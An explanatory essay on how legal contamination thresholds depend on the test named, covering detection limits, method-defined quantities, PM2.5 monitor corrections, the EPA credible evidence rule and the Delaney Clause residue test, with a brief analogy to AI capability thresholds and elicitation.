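# Fixed reference methods versus best available methods in threshold rules

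## What does a legal threshold need to say about measurement?

A threshold rule forbids something, or triggers a duty, once a measured quantity exceeds a set limit. Food inspectors apply such rules to toxins in nuts, water suppliers to pesticides and metals, and sports bodies to drugs in an athlete's urine. The amounts are too small to see, so the rules can be applied only with laboratory tests, which keep improving.

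Rule-makers have dealt with improvements in measurement in two main ways. A *fixed-method rule* names the test whose result counts, or freezes the limit at what a test could measure on a given date. A *best-method rule* accepts a result from the most sensitive valid test now available. The same bottle of water can be lawful under one rule and unlawful under the other.

### The quantity, the number and the test

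Every threshold rule has three parts: the quantity it limits, the number at which it sets the threshold, and the test that shows which side of the threshold a sample falls on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the amounts at which it will take legal action against food, and the first two parts are clear for many entries. FDA's *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances in Human Food* (2000) sets the level for aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce in nuts and grain, at 20 parts per billion in peanuts and 0.5 parts per billion in milk.

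A legal threshold needs to specify the test as well as the number, though the test is easier to overlook. For glazed pottery, the FDA states the limit on lead in micrograms per millilitre of "leaching solution", the liquid that draws lead out of the glaze. A stronger liquid or a longer soak would draw out more, so leached lead is a *method-defined quantity*, one that has no value apart from the test that produces it. The FDA also specifies how to use the results from several pieces. It applies the limit to the average of six plates, but for cups, one of six over the limit is enough to fail.

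Chlordane, an insecticide made up of several related compounds, shows why a legal threshold may need to include measurement instructions. FDA's limit for fish is 0.3 parts per million for all the compounds together, but a compound counts toward the total only if the laboratory measures it at 0.02 parts per million or more and confirms its identity. Without this rule, two laboratories could treat the small components differently and report different totals for the same fish.

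### When the number is "none"

Some rules set no numerical limit. Where FDA has set no level for a contaminant, it may act against a product "at the minimal detectable level". US federal regulations also let it set a tolerance that prohibits "any detectable amount" of an added poison in food. A US statute on cancer-causing drugs for livestock allows "no residue" in meat.

When a rule allows none of a substance, the effective threshold is the smallest amount the test can detect, because a laboratory can show only that any amount present is below that. If the best laboratories can detect 10 parts per billion, "none" means less than 10. Once they can detect 0.1, the rule is a hundred times stricter, even though legislators haven't changed it.

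The difference between "not detected" and "absent" matters for health as well as for law. Smith (1991), in *Regional Guidance on Handling Chemical Concentration Data Near the Detection Limit*, written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of trichloroethene, an industrial solvent. If it is not detected in drinking water by a test with a detection limit of 50 parts per billion, the risk may still be unacceptable, whereas with a limit of 0.05 parts per billion the risk is acceptable. In one of Smith's worked cases, the risk at the detection limit is five in a million, so a household well where nothing was detected could still carry a risk close to that.

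### Detection limits and quantitation limits

Chemists use two main figures to describe the smallest amounts a test can detect and measure. The *detection limit* is the lowest amount the test can reliably distinguish from none. The *quantitation limit*, which is higher, is the lowest amount it can measure with acceptable precision. Between the two, an analyst can say that the substance is present but can only estimate how much there is.

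Both figures come from the noise of the test. A laboratory takes a blank, a sample with no detectable amount of the substance in it, and measures it repeatedly. The readings scatter, and their standard deviation, *s*, expresses how widely. Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2014), a guide for analytical laboratories, suggests ten measurements and gives the usual formulas:

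detection limit = 3 × *s*

quantitation limit = 10 × *s*

When a reading is ten times *s*, the scatter is 10 percent of the reading, which is what "acceptable precision" normally means here. Some laboratories use 5 or 6 times *s* instead and accept a scatter of 20 or 17 percent.

Suppose a laboratory tests water for a pesticide, and its blanks have a standard deviation of 0.03 micrograms per litre (µg/L). Its detection limit is 0.09 µg/L and its quantitation limit is 0.3 µg/L. A sample containing 0.05 µg/L falls below both, so the laboratory reports "not detected". The laboratory then buys an instrument with a tenth of the noise, which lowers the limits to 0.009 and 0.03 µg/L. The same sample is now above both, and the laboratory reports "0.05 µg/L". If the law allows no pesticide in the water, the supplier has gone from compliance to breach even though the water hasn't changed.

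The example is slightly simplified, because a test near its limit makes two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a clean sample that the laboratory declares contaminated, and a *false negative* is a contaminated sample that it passes. If the old instrument's errors follow a bell curve, the bottle at 0.05 would give a reading above 0.09 about one time in eleven, so a supplier who sent in enough such bottles would eventually get a "detected" result.

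How often each error occurs depends on where the laboratory puts its decision line. Mocak, Bond and colleagues (1997), in *A Statistical Overview of Standard (IUPAC and ACS) and New Procedures*, calculated the rates for a line at three standard deviations. A blank crosses it only 0.135 percent of the time, but a sample with a concentration exactly at the detection limit falls below it half the time. For misses to be as rare as false alarms, the concentration would have to be equivalent to six standard deviations, which is 0.18 µg/L on the old instrument. They also point out that the factor of 10 in the quantitation limit is a convention with no statistical significance.

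Another convention, which international chemistry bodies recommend, leads to a different conclusion about the same bottle. As *The edge of reason* (Ellison, 2019) explains, it separates two questions that the three-standard-deviation rule combines. The first is how high a reading must be before the laboratory declares the substance present. This level, the *critical value*, is about 1.645 × *s* above the average blank, and 5 percent of samples without the substance will exceed it. The second is how much of the substance a sample must contain for its reading to exceed the critical value 95 percent of the time. This amount, the detection limit, is about 3.3 × *s*. On the old instrument, with blanks that average zero, the critical value is 0.049 µg/L and the detection limit is 0.099 µg/L.

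A laboratory that sets its cutoff at three standard deviations reports a reading of 0.05 as "not detected", while one that uses the critical value reports it as "detected". The lower cutoff produces about 500 false alarms in 10,000 clean samples instead of 14. A law that prohibits "any detectable amount" specifies neither the cutoff nor the instrument.

*Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account by the US standards institute NIST of a 1968 paper by the chemist L. A. Currie, explains that the critical value is for judging a single result, whereas the detection and quantitation limits describe the capability of the measurement process. Writers have never agreed on the terms, though. Ellison notes that many called the critical value the "detection limit", and Smith lists six different lower limits from a single EPA manual.

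Some regulators write the measurement procedure into the law. For permits to discharge waste water, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines the detection limit as the lowest concentration that a laboratory can distinguish from blanks with 99 percent confidence, and it prescribes the procedure in an appendix. The result still depends on how the laboratory carries out the procedure. EPA's *Method Detection Limit*, a set of answers to laboratories' questions, notes that many laboratories took the measurements just after servicing the instrument, when every consumable part was new, and so obtained a best-case figure. The 2016 revision of the procedure requires laboratories to spread the measurements over the year.

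That revision also added blanks to the calculation, which had previously used only samples with a known added dose. EPA added them because, as detectors become more sensitive, traces of contamination in the laboratory and its supplies can matter more than the detector does. A laboratory now calculates one limit from the dosed samples and another from the blanks, and uses the higher one. So the worked example's assumption that a tenfold better detector gives a tenfold lower limit does not always hold.

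Tests that give only a yes or no result have no standard deviation to multiply, so Eurachem advises running samples of known concentration and counting the positive results. In its illustration, a test with a stated cut-off of 100 µg/L gives ten positives out of ten at 130 µg/L, nine at 100, five at 75, one at 50 and none at 20. The results change gradually over a range of concentrations rather than sharply at the cut-off, and over that range a "no" becomes steadily more reliable as evidence that the sample is below the cut-off.

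### The two designs and the forms between them

The bottle at 0.05 µg/L shows how changing the laboratory's instrument affects the outcome under each design. The table uses three standard deviations as the criterion for detection, and its last row assumes that toxicologists have put the harmful level at 0.04 µg/L.

| Rule | With the old instrument | With the new instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Best-method rule: nothing that the best valid test can detect | Lawful | Unlawful |
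| Fixed-method rule: nothing that the old instrument can detect | Lawful | Lawful, since only the old instrument counts |
| Fixed-method rule: no more than 0.3 µg/L, the old quantitation limit | Lawful | Lawful |
| Number set from risk: no more than 0.04 µg/L by any valid test | Unlawful, but the laboratory cannot show it | Unlawful, and the laboratory can show it |

The first and last rows both end in a breach, but for different reasons. In the first, the best-method rule lowered the limit from 0.09 to 0.009, so a supplier can fairly complain that the rule changed. In the last, the risk-based limit stayed the same, and the new instrument showed that the water had exceeded it all along. The supplier can then complain only that the breach was detected.

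A threshold set from risk, with any valid test allowed, is thus an intermediate form. The rule must define what makes a test valid, and rule-makers usually do this with *performance criteria*, which are requirements on sensitivity, precision and identification that any test must meet, whatever its technique. This form is also hard to apply when the threshold is lower than laboratories can measure. EPA faces this problem with discharge permits, and its position is that the permit holder should use the most sensitive test on an approved list. This is a best-method rule limited to approved tests, so a newly invented test has no effect until EPA approves it.

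Another intermediate form names a single test and sets a date for reconsidering it. The threshold then moves only on dates known in advance, not whenever a laboratory buys a better machine. Between reviews, the rule can fall behind what laboratories can detect.

One set of rules can combine several of these forms. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has approved an *International Standard for Laboratories* for use from 1 January 2027. It sets numerical limits for some substances, while for others a laboratory need only identify the drug in the sample. WADA sets a concentration that every laboratory must be able to detect, and expects individual laboratories to detect lower ones. For some drugs, however, it also sets a *reporting level*, below which a laboratory does not report a finding even if it can detect the drug. Chemists tend to dislike such cut-offs. Ellison argues that low readings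 are less certain but not meaningless, and that suppressing them distorts averages and trends.

### What exactly stays fixed

People who ask for a "fixed" standard may want any of three things, and they behave differently over time.

A legal threshold can specify a fixed technique. FDA's instructions for chlordane do this, since the analyst chooses the reference standard by the pattern that the residue makes in gas chromatography, a way of separating a mixture into its components. A threshold of "none, by this technique" can still tighten, because a laboratory with cleaner glassware and steadier staff gets less noise out of the same technique, but it tightens more slowly than "none, by any technique".

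A rule can instead set its threshold at the quantitation limit of a certain date and keep it there. FDA normally measures the pesticide benzene hexachloride in the fat of rabbits. When a rabbit is too lean for that, FDA tests the whole edible portion and applies 0.1 parts per million, "the limit of determination", which is another name for the quantitation limit. Laboratories that could measure a hundredth of that amount would still apply 0.1. They may use any technique, but the threshold is based on what chemists could once measure and doesn't indicate what level harms people who eat rabbit.

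The third possibility is to fix the number on grounds unrelated to measurement, which need not be health grounds. FDA bases its action levels on how far a contaminant is unavoidable, and warns that they do not permit contamination that producers could avoid. The aflatoxin limit of 20 parts per billion is therefore stable, but it does not mean that 19 parts per billion is safe.

A fixed reference method lets a producer design a process around a stable limit and a regulator compare this year's results with those of ten years ago. But as Smith's solvent example shows, a rule tied to an insensitive test can pass water that makes people ill. More sensitive tests bring a rule closer to the risk only up to a point. Suppose harm begins at 0.04 µg/L. A test with a detection limit of 0.09 µg/L passes some harmful water, and a better instrument corrects that. A test with a detection limit of 0.009 µg/L,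 however, fails water at 0.02 µg/L, which by assumption harms nobody. Once the detection limit is below the level at which harm begins, further improvements in testing make a best-method rule stricter without preventing any more harm.

The question of when stability is worth more than closeness to the underlying risk also arises for artificial intelligence. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires safeguards or other action. Applying it requires a test, and the result depends on how much effort the tester puts into *elicitation*, or bringing out what the model can do. A model that scores below the threshold in one test may reach it in the next with better prompts and tools, even though nobody has changed the model.

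## When does changing the test change the rule?

A glass of tap water contains a certain amount of lead whether or not anyone tests it. If two laboratories measure that amount with different instruments and get different results, at least one result is wrong. Switching to a better test makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't change what a limit on lead means.

Many discharge permits limit biochemical oxygen demand, which is a method-defined quantity, meaning that the test procedure is part of its definition. An analyst seals a water sample in a bottle, keeps it in the dark at 20°C for five days, and measures how much of the dissolved oxygen the bacteria have used up. The five-day period is a convention; the figure would be higher after seven days, and neither figure is the true one. The amount of lead that leaches out of a glazed plate is also method-defined, as is an AI model's score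 on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks.

### Limits that belong to one test

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, through which the UN's food and health agencies set international food standards, classifies its methods of analysis partly by whether the method defines the result. Under FAO's published definition, a Type I or "defining" method is one whose result has no meaning apart from the method. One example is measuring moisture in food as loss on drying. The result is the weight a sample loses in an oven at a set temperature over a set time, and some of that weight may not be water.

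| Codex type | Purpose | Can another test replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| I, defining | Produces a value that exists only by this method | No |
| II, reference | Settles disputes and calibrates other tests where no Type I method applies | Yes, for routine work |
| III, approved alternative | Routine control and inspection | Yes, if the other test meets Codex's criteria |
| IV, tentative | Traditional or new methods for which Codex has not yet settled the criteria | Undecided |

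Gluten is a Type I case. The Codex standard lets a food carry the label "gluten-free" if it contains no more than 20 milligrams of gluten per kilogram, and it designates an antibody test, the R5 immunoassay, as the method. Gluten is a mixture of many proteins in proportions that vary with the grain, so a laboratory can't measure it as a single molecule. The R5 antibody attaches to a short sequence of amino acids that recurs in the proteins harmful to people with coeliac disease. The laboratory converts the test signal into an amount of those proteins, then doubles it, assuming they make up half of all gluten. An antibody that attaches to a different sequence can give a different figure for the same loaf. A bread that measured 15 milligrams per kilogram by R5 and 24 by another kit would be within the limit, because the standard defines the limit by the R5 result.

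A regulator who wants to move such a limit to a better test may hope to convert the number. Oxygen demand shows why this often fails. The oxygen that bacteria have used after *t* days roughly follows

demand = *L* × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

where *L* is the amount they would use eventually and *k* is how fast they work. Suppose a permit allows 30 milligrams per litre over five days, and two factories both discharge water at 28. The regulator then switches to a seven-day test, which captures more of the oxygen that a river would lose. The first factory's waste is easy to digest (*k* = 0.23 per day), and its water now measures 33. The second factory's waste breaks down more slowly (*k* = 0.10), and its water measures 36. If the limit stays at 30, both factories are in breach. If the regulator raises it to 35 to compensate, one passes and the other fails. No single number reproduces the old rule, because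 the two tests rank the factories differently.

In a method-defined test, the procedure sets the true value, so a laboratory can reduce the scatter between repeat measurements but cannot get closer to that value. A best-method rule therefore gives no reason to change the test, because any supposedly better test measures something else, and adopting it means writing a new limit.

### Requirements in place of a named test

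For lead or a drug residue, a rule-maker can leave the choice of test open and specify how good the test must be. Codex calls this the criteria approach. According to FAO's *Appendix III. Amendments to the Procedural Manual*, a food standard can contain numerical performance criteria for Type II and III methods, such as the share of a known added amount that the test must recover. Some of these criteria depend on the legal limit. For legal limits of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram and above, the test's detection limit must be no more than a tenth of the legal limit, and its quantitation limit no more than a fifth. A laboratory checking grain against a lead limit of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram can thus use any instrument that detects 0.02 and measures 0.04, provided it also meets the precision and recovery requirements.

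The European Union applies the same idea to veterinary drugs in Implementing Regulation 2021/808, which covers tests for residues in meat, milk and other animal products. A laboratory has to show that it has found the drug and not a similar molecule, and its evidence is scored in "identification points". Separating the sample by chromatography earns one point. In mass spectrometry, which sorts charged molecules and their fragments by mass, selecting the drug's parent ion on a low-resolution instrument earns another, and each characteristic fragment earns one and a half. Two fragments bring the total to five, the number required for a banned drug, while an authorised drug needs four. High-resolution instruments earn more points per ion, so a laboratory with a newer machine can reach five with a different combination of ions.

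The regulation also caps the rate of false alarms. For a banned drug with no numerical limit, the laboratory sets its decision threshold so that a clean sample would exceed it no more than 1 percent of the time. For an authorised drug with a residue limit, the maximum false alarm rate is 5 percent.

These criteria set only a minimum quality for the test, so where the law allows none of a substance, the effective threshold can still fall as instruments improve.

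### Showing that two tests agree

A regulator can also keep a reference method and accept other tests that give nearly the same results. The United States does this for PM2.5, the mass of airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. Under the reference method, a sampler draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory weighs the filter before and after at a controlled temperature and humidity. The method defines the quantity being measured, because the result depends on how much water the particles hold at weighing and how much volatile material has evaporated.

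Filters take labour and give only one figure a day, so EPA also approves "equivalent methods", most of them automatic monitors that report every hour. The manufacturer runs its monitor next to reference samplers at several sites and plots one set of readings against the other. For automatic monitors, the slope of the fitted line must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the intercept and correlation must also meet set limits. For monitors in service, EPA's goal is a bias of no more than 10 percent.

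Local agencies make their own comparisons. Li (2024) describes one at Rubidoux, a station near a busy highway with the highest PM2.5 in California's South Coast Air Basin. A filter sampler there runs alongside three makes of automatic monitor. Li notes that switching from filters to automatic monitors would reduce labour but might change the "design values", the multi-year figures that EPA compares with the legal limits.

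The Teledyne T640, one of the monitors at Rubidoux, shines light on particles and infers their mass from how they scatter it. EPA (2024) acknowledges that published studies found it generally reads higher than the reference method. The size of the bias varies by place. An analysis listed in *Journal Articles* by NCASI, a research body that serves the forest-products industry, found that equivalent monitors of all kinds averaged 22 percent above the reference samplers. Light-scattering monitors, most of them T640s, averaged 28 percent above, and 41 percent in rural areas. The analysis estimated that design values could be 13 to 21 percent too high where agencies relied on equivalent monitors to decide compliance. The industry has an interest in lower readings, but the direction of the bias is not in dispute.

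Correcting such data takes only a straight line. NACAA's *Felton Correction an Iowa Example*, which comes from an association of state and local air agencies, fits

*e* = *m* × *f* + *b*

to pairs of readings, with *e* for the automatic monitor and *f* for the filter. Solving for *f* gives the corrected value, (*e* − *b*) / *m*. If *m* were 1.2 and *b* were 0.5, a monitor reading of 11.3 micrograms per cubic metre would become 9.0. Georgia EPD (2026), the state's air regulator, had first recommended something simpler: from its data for 2018 to 2022, it calculated that multiplying every T640 reading by 0.82 brought the results closest to the filters.

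EPA and Teledyne instead produced a formula that varies with temperature and concentration. EPA approved it in April 2023, and Hanley (2024) reports that agencies were using it that year on every T640 that served as a site's primary monitor. In May 2024, EPA applied the formula to data going back to 2017 (*Update of PM2.5 Data From T640/T640X PM Mass Monitors*, 2024). The consultancy ALL4's *4 The Record articles* put the average reduction at 20 percent.

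The correction mattered more for compliance because EPA had just cut the annual limit, in February 2024, from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre. At Georgia's factor of 0.82, a place whose monitor had averaged from 9.1 to 11.0 would drop to 9.0 or below. Those places already met the old limit, but they would need the correction to meet the new one. According to Gantt (2024), the design values that EPA released in August 2024, for 2021 to 2023, include the corrected data.

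The uncorrected readings had already harmed some places. NR3 Coalition (2026), which petitioned EPA on behalf of members who are cutting emissions, cites Klamath Falls, Oregon. According to comments quoted in the petition, the state regulator had to accept biased data there, and the community's efforts to clean its air "were seemingly invalidated".

The correction also leaves gaps. AAPCA (2026), another association of air agencies, complains that neither Teledyne nor EPA has told it of further work on readings during wildfire smoke. ALL4 reports that EPA plans no corrections for other makes of monitor, although industry groups say some also read high. EPA's approval lets agencies run a T640 with or without the formula, so an approved method can give two different readings of the same air. EPA's guide to the data (2024) says the agency has kept both the original and corrected versions of its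 older data, and that the corrected versions are more likely to meet its goal for bias.

"Bias" here means the difference between a monitor's reading and the filter's. If a light-scattering monitor registered particles that evaporate from a filter before anyone weighs it, EPA would still have to count the difference as error, because the filter defines the quantity. Even a monitor that meets EPA's 10 percent goal can change whether the air passes. Air at 8.5 by the filter could measure 9.3 on such a monitor.

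### Enforcing a limit with a different test

Equivalence studies determine in advance which other tests count. US regulators and industry have disputed a harder case for decades, in which the law names one test but the government uses other evidence to prove a breach.

Much of that dispute concerned smoke. Many plants face a limit on opacity, the share of light that a plume blocks. The reference test, Method 9, requires a trained observer to look at the plume with the sun at a certain angle. A continuous opacity monitor measures opacity at all hours, using its own calibrated lamp. EPA uses such monitors to certify the observers.

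In *United States v. Kaiser Steel Corp.* (1984), EPA offered expert testimony about smoke on days when nobody had performed Method 9. The federal district court in California excluded the testimony and limited EPA to the days with an observation. EPA, in *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997), and its critics Howard, Guerrero and Ohta, in *Test Methods Matter* (2010), both describe the ruling this way, but they disagree about how broadly it applies. EPA maintains that the court was interpreting the agency's regulations, which the agency could amend, and not the Clean Air Act.

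Industry relied mainly on an older case, *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In it, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that a significant difference between the techniques EPA used to derive a standard and those it prescribed for checking compliance raised questions about the standard's validity. The reasoning is sound, because EPA set many emission limits by testing well-run plants and choosing a number they could meet. If a different test gives results 20 percent higher, the same plants may fail, and the limit no longer reflects what good equipment can achieve.

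It does not follow that only the original test may prove a violation. EPA replied that the court had been reviewing how the agency set a standard, not how it proved a violation. It added that in *National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980) the same court had rejected the claim that only reference-test data can support a standard. EPA has the stronger argument, because according to a later opinion of the court, *Portland Cement* required EPA to explain the discrepancy between its two methods, which is a weaker demand than a ban on other evidence.

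The effect of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 is also disputed. The amendments require courts to consider "any credible evidence" of how long a violation lasted when setting a penalty. EPA reads this as overruling *Kaiser Steel*, and a Senate committee report supports that reading, though the statute doesn't mention the case. Howard and colleagues answer that the phrase appears only in the list of penalty factors and does not address whether a violation occurred.

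EPA's 1997 rule removed the doubt from its regulations. It lets regulators, citizens and plants use any credible evidence "relevant to whether a source would have been in compliance" if someone had performed the proper test. The reference test therefore remains the benchmark, and other evidence is used to estimate its result. Waxman, Schiffer and colleagues (1999), in their Supreme Court brief in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA*, specify that the substitute must reliably measure the pollutant in the same concentration or mass, over the same period.

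EPA's practical case was strong. Reference tests typically took place once every five years and could cost up to $100,000. Plants usually scheduled and ran the tests themselves, so they could tune their equipment beforehand. Pennsylvania officials estimated that continuous monitoring might be 50 times more likely to catch a violation than an on-site inspection.

Industry objected that the rule made every limit stricter without the procedure the law requires for doing so. A newer, more sensitive test might detect emissions over the limit where the original would have shown none. Some companies also argued that EPA had designed certain limits on the assumption that plants would meet them 95 percent of the time and be tested once a year. A plant that exceeds its limit 5 percent of the time fails a yearly test about once in twenty years. A monitor that runs all year would record about 440 hours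 over the limit every year, even though the plant's emissions and the legal limit are unchanged.

EPA compared the rule to giving police radar guns, which catches more speeders but doesn't change the speed limit. It pointed out that the Act defines an emission limit as one that applies "on a continuous basis", and that its regulations already excused periods such as start-up and breakdown. It also cited data from its Midwestern region, where 95 percent of the plants with sulphur dioxide monitors met their limits at least about 97 percent of the time.

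The radar comparison is a good answer to the complaint about frequency if the duty was always continuous, and the statute's wording supports EPA on that point. Industry had some reason to think the duty was not continuous, because EPA had said in the 1970s that it would not bring cases based only on data from certain monitors. EPA later explained that those monitors had been costly and less reliable. The comparison is a weaker answer to the complaint about sensitivity, because a radar gun that reads 10 percent high does lower the speed limit in practice. Only the requirement to relate other evidence to the reference test guards against that.

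More than eighty groups challenged the rule, but the appeals court declined to decide the case. Randolph (1998) wrote for the court in *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* that there were "too many imponderables". EPA had about 130 reference tests, other evidence might alter some standards but not others, and the promise to relate such evidence to the reference test was "highly abstruse". If EPA used the rule against a company, the company could then argue that the rule had changed its limit.

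Later courts decided the question case by case. In *Sierra Club v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2005), environmental groups relied on data from a coal plant's own opacity monitor. Method 9 had covered at most 0.5 percent of the plant's operating time. Alabama had adopted its version of the credible evidence rule in 1999, and the court refused to apply it to earlier years. The court observed that EPA would have had no reason to insist that every state adopt the federal rule if that rule changed nothing.

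Howard and colleagues, who defended San Diego Gas & Electric, describe a criminal asbestos case in which the government fared worse. By their summary, federal law regulates certain building materials only if they contain more than 1 percent asbestos "as determined by a specified method", and that method averages the layers of a sample. Prosecutors based the charges on a 1993 method that departed from the averaging procedure and that EPA had never adopted by rulemaking. The trial court dismissed the asbestos counts in 2006, holding that EPA could not substitute a test in this way. After a second indictment, an appeals court agreed in 2009 that the credible evidence rule did not require a judge to admit the samples. A court in Wisconsin has since rejected the view that the 1993 method needed a rulemaking.

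The choice between such methods can decide whether the law applies. Suppose one layer of a pipe coating makes up a tenth of the coating's weight and is 5 percent asbestos, while the other layers contain none. Averaged over the whole coating, the asbestos content is 0.5 percent and the material is unregulated. If each layer is measured separately, the result for that one layer is 5 percent, and removing the coating carelessly can be a crime. Two laboratories could report these different results even if both measured the asbestos correctly.

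## Must a regulator adopt a more sensitive test once one exists?

In the smoke and asbestos cases, the government tried to prove a breach with a test other than the one the law named. Under US law on cancer-causing animal drugs, the question is instead whether the government has to replace its approved test when chemists invent a better one. A company may sell such a drug only if an approved test finds no residue of it in meat, so the choice of test can decide whether the drug stays on the market. In December 1994, EPA and FDA asked the Justice Department what the law required. Its Office of Legal Counsel answered in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (13 October 1995). The office concluded that FDA had wide freedom to choose a test but almost none in interpreting the result.

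### The Delaney Clause and its exception

In 1958 Congress required companies to prove that their food additives were safe. The same law contained the Delaney Clause, which forbids the FDA from finding an additive safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The clause also covered drugs that farmers mix into animal feed, including diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that leaves an animal's body quickly. If a farmer stopped giving DES early enough before slaughter, chemists might detect none in the meat.

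In 1962 Congress made an exception to the Delaney Clause, known as the DES proviso, for cancer-causing drugs in animal feed. FDA may allow such a drug if it does not harm the animals and if approved "methods of examination" will find "no residue" in their meat, milk or eggs. The legal scholar Richard Merrill, whom the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, pointed out how far this departs from the original ban, which applies as soon as someone adds a carcinogen. The exception depends instead on whether a test detects one in the food.

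Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had proposed the exception in a letter to a House committee in May 1960. He wanted the government to name the tests so that companies, laboratories and inspectors would know in advance which results counted. Some witnesses feared that the department would use "a never-ending search for more and more delicate methods of analysis" to cancel approvals it had already given. Flemming called the fear unjustified. He wrote that once the department had settled on a suitable degree of sensitivity, it would not require a change "until new scientific developments clearly demonstrate the need".

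Representative Leonor Sullivan thought this too trusting. In 1962 she reminded the House of chickens treated with a carcinogenic hormone that the government had considered safe. Chemists later found the hormone in the birds' skin, and taking the meat off the market cost $10 million. New tests too often revealed residues that earlier ones had missed, she said, "but by then the damage is done". She moved to delete the exception, but the House rejected her amendment by voice vote. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, nobody disputed her description of how the exception would work. Congress had therefore been warned that approved tests would miss some carcinogenic residues.

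### The 1995 opinion

FDA once held that it should generally adopt the best available test, which is a best-method rule. In 1987 it instead issued regulations based on risk. FDA would calculate the amount of residue that posed no significant risk of cancer and require a test that could detect that amount. It would treat any smaller amount as "no residue", even if the test detected it.

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that FDA may reject a test as too insensitive, even when the rejection leaves a drug with no approved test and therefore no legal route to market. The company has to prove that the drug is safe, and FDA would be presuming safety if it had to accept a test that could miss a dangerous amount.

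Two federal appeals court decisions complicated this conclusion. *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) and *Les v. Reilly* (1992) held that the Delaney Clause applies to a cancer-causing additive however trivial the risk. This suggested that FDA might not be allowed to consider risk when judging tests either. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the agencies in those cases had cited low risk to avoid applying the ban, whereas FDA's rejection of a weak test brings the ban into force. It added that the exception has its own wording and history.

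Under the opinion, FDA need not replace an approved test when a more sensitive one appears. The argument for replacement is that if the approved test misses an amount that a better test would find, keeping it in effect permits a small dose of a carcinogen, and the Delaney Clause permits none. Abraham Ribicoff, Flemming's successor, told Congress in 1962 that the exception would leave that principle "unimpaired".

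The Office of Legal Counsel answered that the exception imposes no duty to revisit tests and had always depended on what a test could detect. Flemming's assurance made sense only if a better test might exist and the department might decline to use it. If the approved test already finds any amount that poses a significant risk, FDA can reasonably decide that it doesn't need a more sensitive one.

This part of the reasoning is weaker than the first. When FDA keeps an older test, a drug that a newer test might remove stays on the market, so the distinction from *Public Citizen* and *Les* no longer supports the argument. The argument then rests on the exception's history, which the opinion itself calls contradictory. The opinion therefore concludes only that the statute does not compel FDA to adopt the best test. A policy of doing so "may be one permissible interpretation", so FDA could return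 to its earlier approach.

The Office of Legal Counsel rejected FDA's definition of "no residue". It concluded that the exception does not apply if the approved test detects the drug, however small the amount. FDA had reasonably argued that chemists can never show that not a single molecule remains, so a literal reading of "no residue" would make the exception useless, and Congress must have meant something more flexible. The Office replied that Congress had required a negative result from an approved test, which a laboratory can supply, rather than proof of absence.

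FDA may therefore approve a test too insensitive to detect harmless residues, but if the approved test does detect a residue, FDA may not disregard it as harmless. The opinion concedes in a footnote that a test "sensitive down to the level of no significant risk, but no further" could produce the same practical results as the definition it rejects. Even so, under the opinion's reasoning, FDA must follow the method Congress prescribed and may not substitute another merely because the results would be similar.

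In the early 1970s the Department of Agriculture found DES in meat using a test that FDA had not approved, and FDA withdrew its approvals of the drug. In *Hess & Clark v. FDA* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned the withdrawals because FDA had not given the manufacturers proper notice of the evidence. It also said that the Delaney Clause was "plainly inapplicable" when only an unapproved test had found a residue. FDA withdrew the approvals again after a full hearing, relying on its general power over unsafe drugs as well as on the clause. The same court upheld that decision in 1980 without ruling on the clause. So a better test does not trigger the clause's ban if FDA has not approved it, though its results may give FDA evidence for acting on other grounds.

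### From a cancer risk to a detection limit

FDA decides how sensitive a test must be by starting with a cancer risk and calculating the corresponding concentration in one tissue of the animal. The steps are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987).

Laboratories feed test animals the drug and the substances it breaks down into, then count the tumours. FDA uses the results to estimate, for each substance tested, the concentration in the diet that would give the animals a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. It calls the lowest of these estimates So. FDA assumes that people whose whole diet contained this concentration would have no significant increase in risk. For carbadox, a drug for pigs, FDA (2023) gives an So of 0.061 parts per billion (ppb), based on the most potent carcinogen that the drug leaves behind.

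Liver is only part of the diet, so it can contain more than So without pushing the whole diet above So. FDA calls the allowable concentration in a particular tissue Sm. For carbadox, Sm is 0.305 ppb in muscle, 0.915 ppb in liver, and 1.830 ppb in kidney and fat. These concentrations are 5, 15 and 30 times So, which correspond to a diet that is one-fifth muscle, one-fifteenth liver or one-thirtieth kidney.

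The carcinogenic residue may consist of several substances, some unidentified, but inspectors need a single substance to look for. FDA therefore selects a *marker*, a substance whose amount tracks that of the carcinogenic residue. The company measures how both decline after an animal's last dose. Rm is the concentration of the marker when the carcinogenic residue has fallen to Sm. FDA can approve a test only if its detection limit is no higher than Rm.

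Suppose a new drug has an So of 0.1 ppb, and FDA monitors it in liver. The calculation is then

Sm = 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 ppb

Rm = 40% × 1.5 = 0.6 ppb

if the marker makes up 40 percent of the carcinogenic residue. A test with a detection limit of 0.5 ppb qualifies, and one with a limit of 0.8 ppb does not. A test with a limit of 0.05 ppb also qualifies, but approving it would have a very different effect on farmers, because of a change that FDA made after the 1995 opinion.

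Under the 1987 regulations, liver contained "no residue" if the marker was at or below Rm. FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term 'No Residue'* (2002) changed the definition to require that the marker be below the detection limit of the approved test. FDA still uses Rm to decide whether a test is good enough, but no longer to decide whether meat passes. The table applies both definitions to four livers.

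| Marker in the liver | 1987 definition | 2002 definition, test with a limit of 0.5 ppb | 2002 definition, test with a limit of 0.05 ppb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 ppb | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.55 ppb | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.1 ppb | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0.03 ppb | Passes | Passes | Passes |

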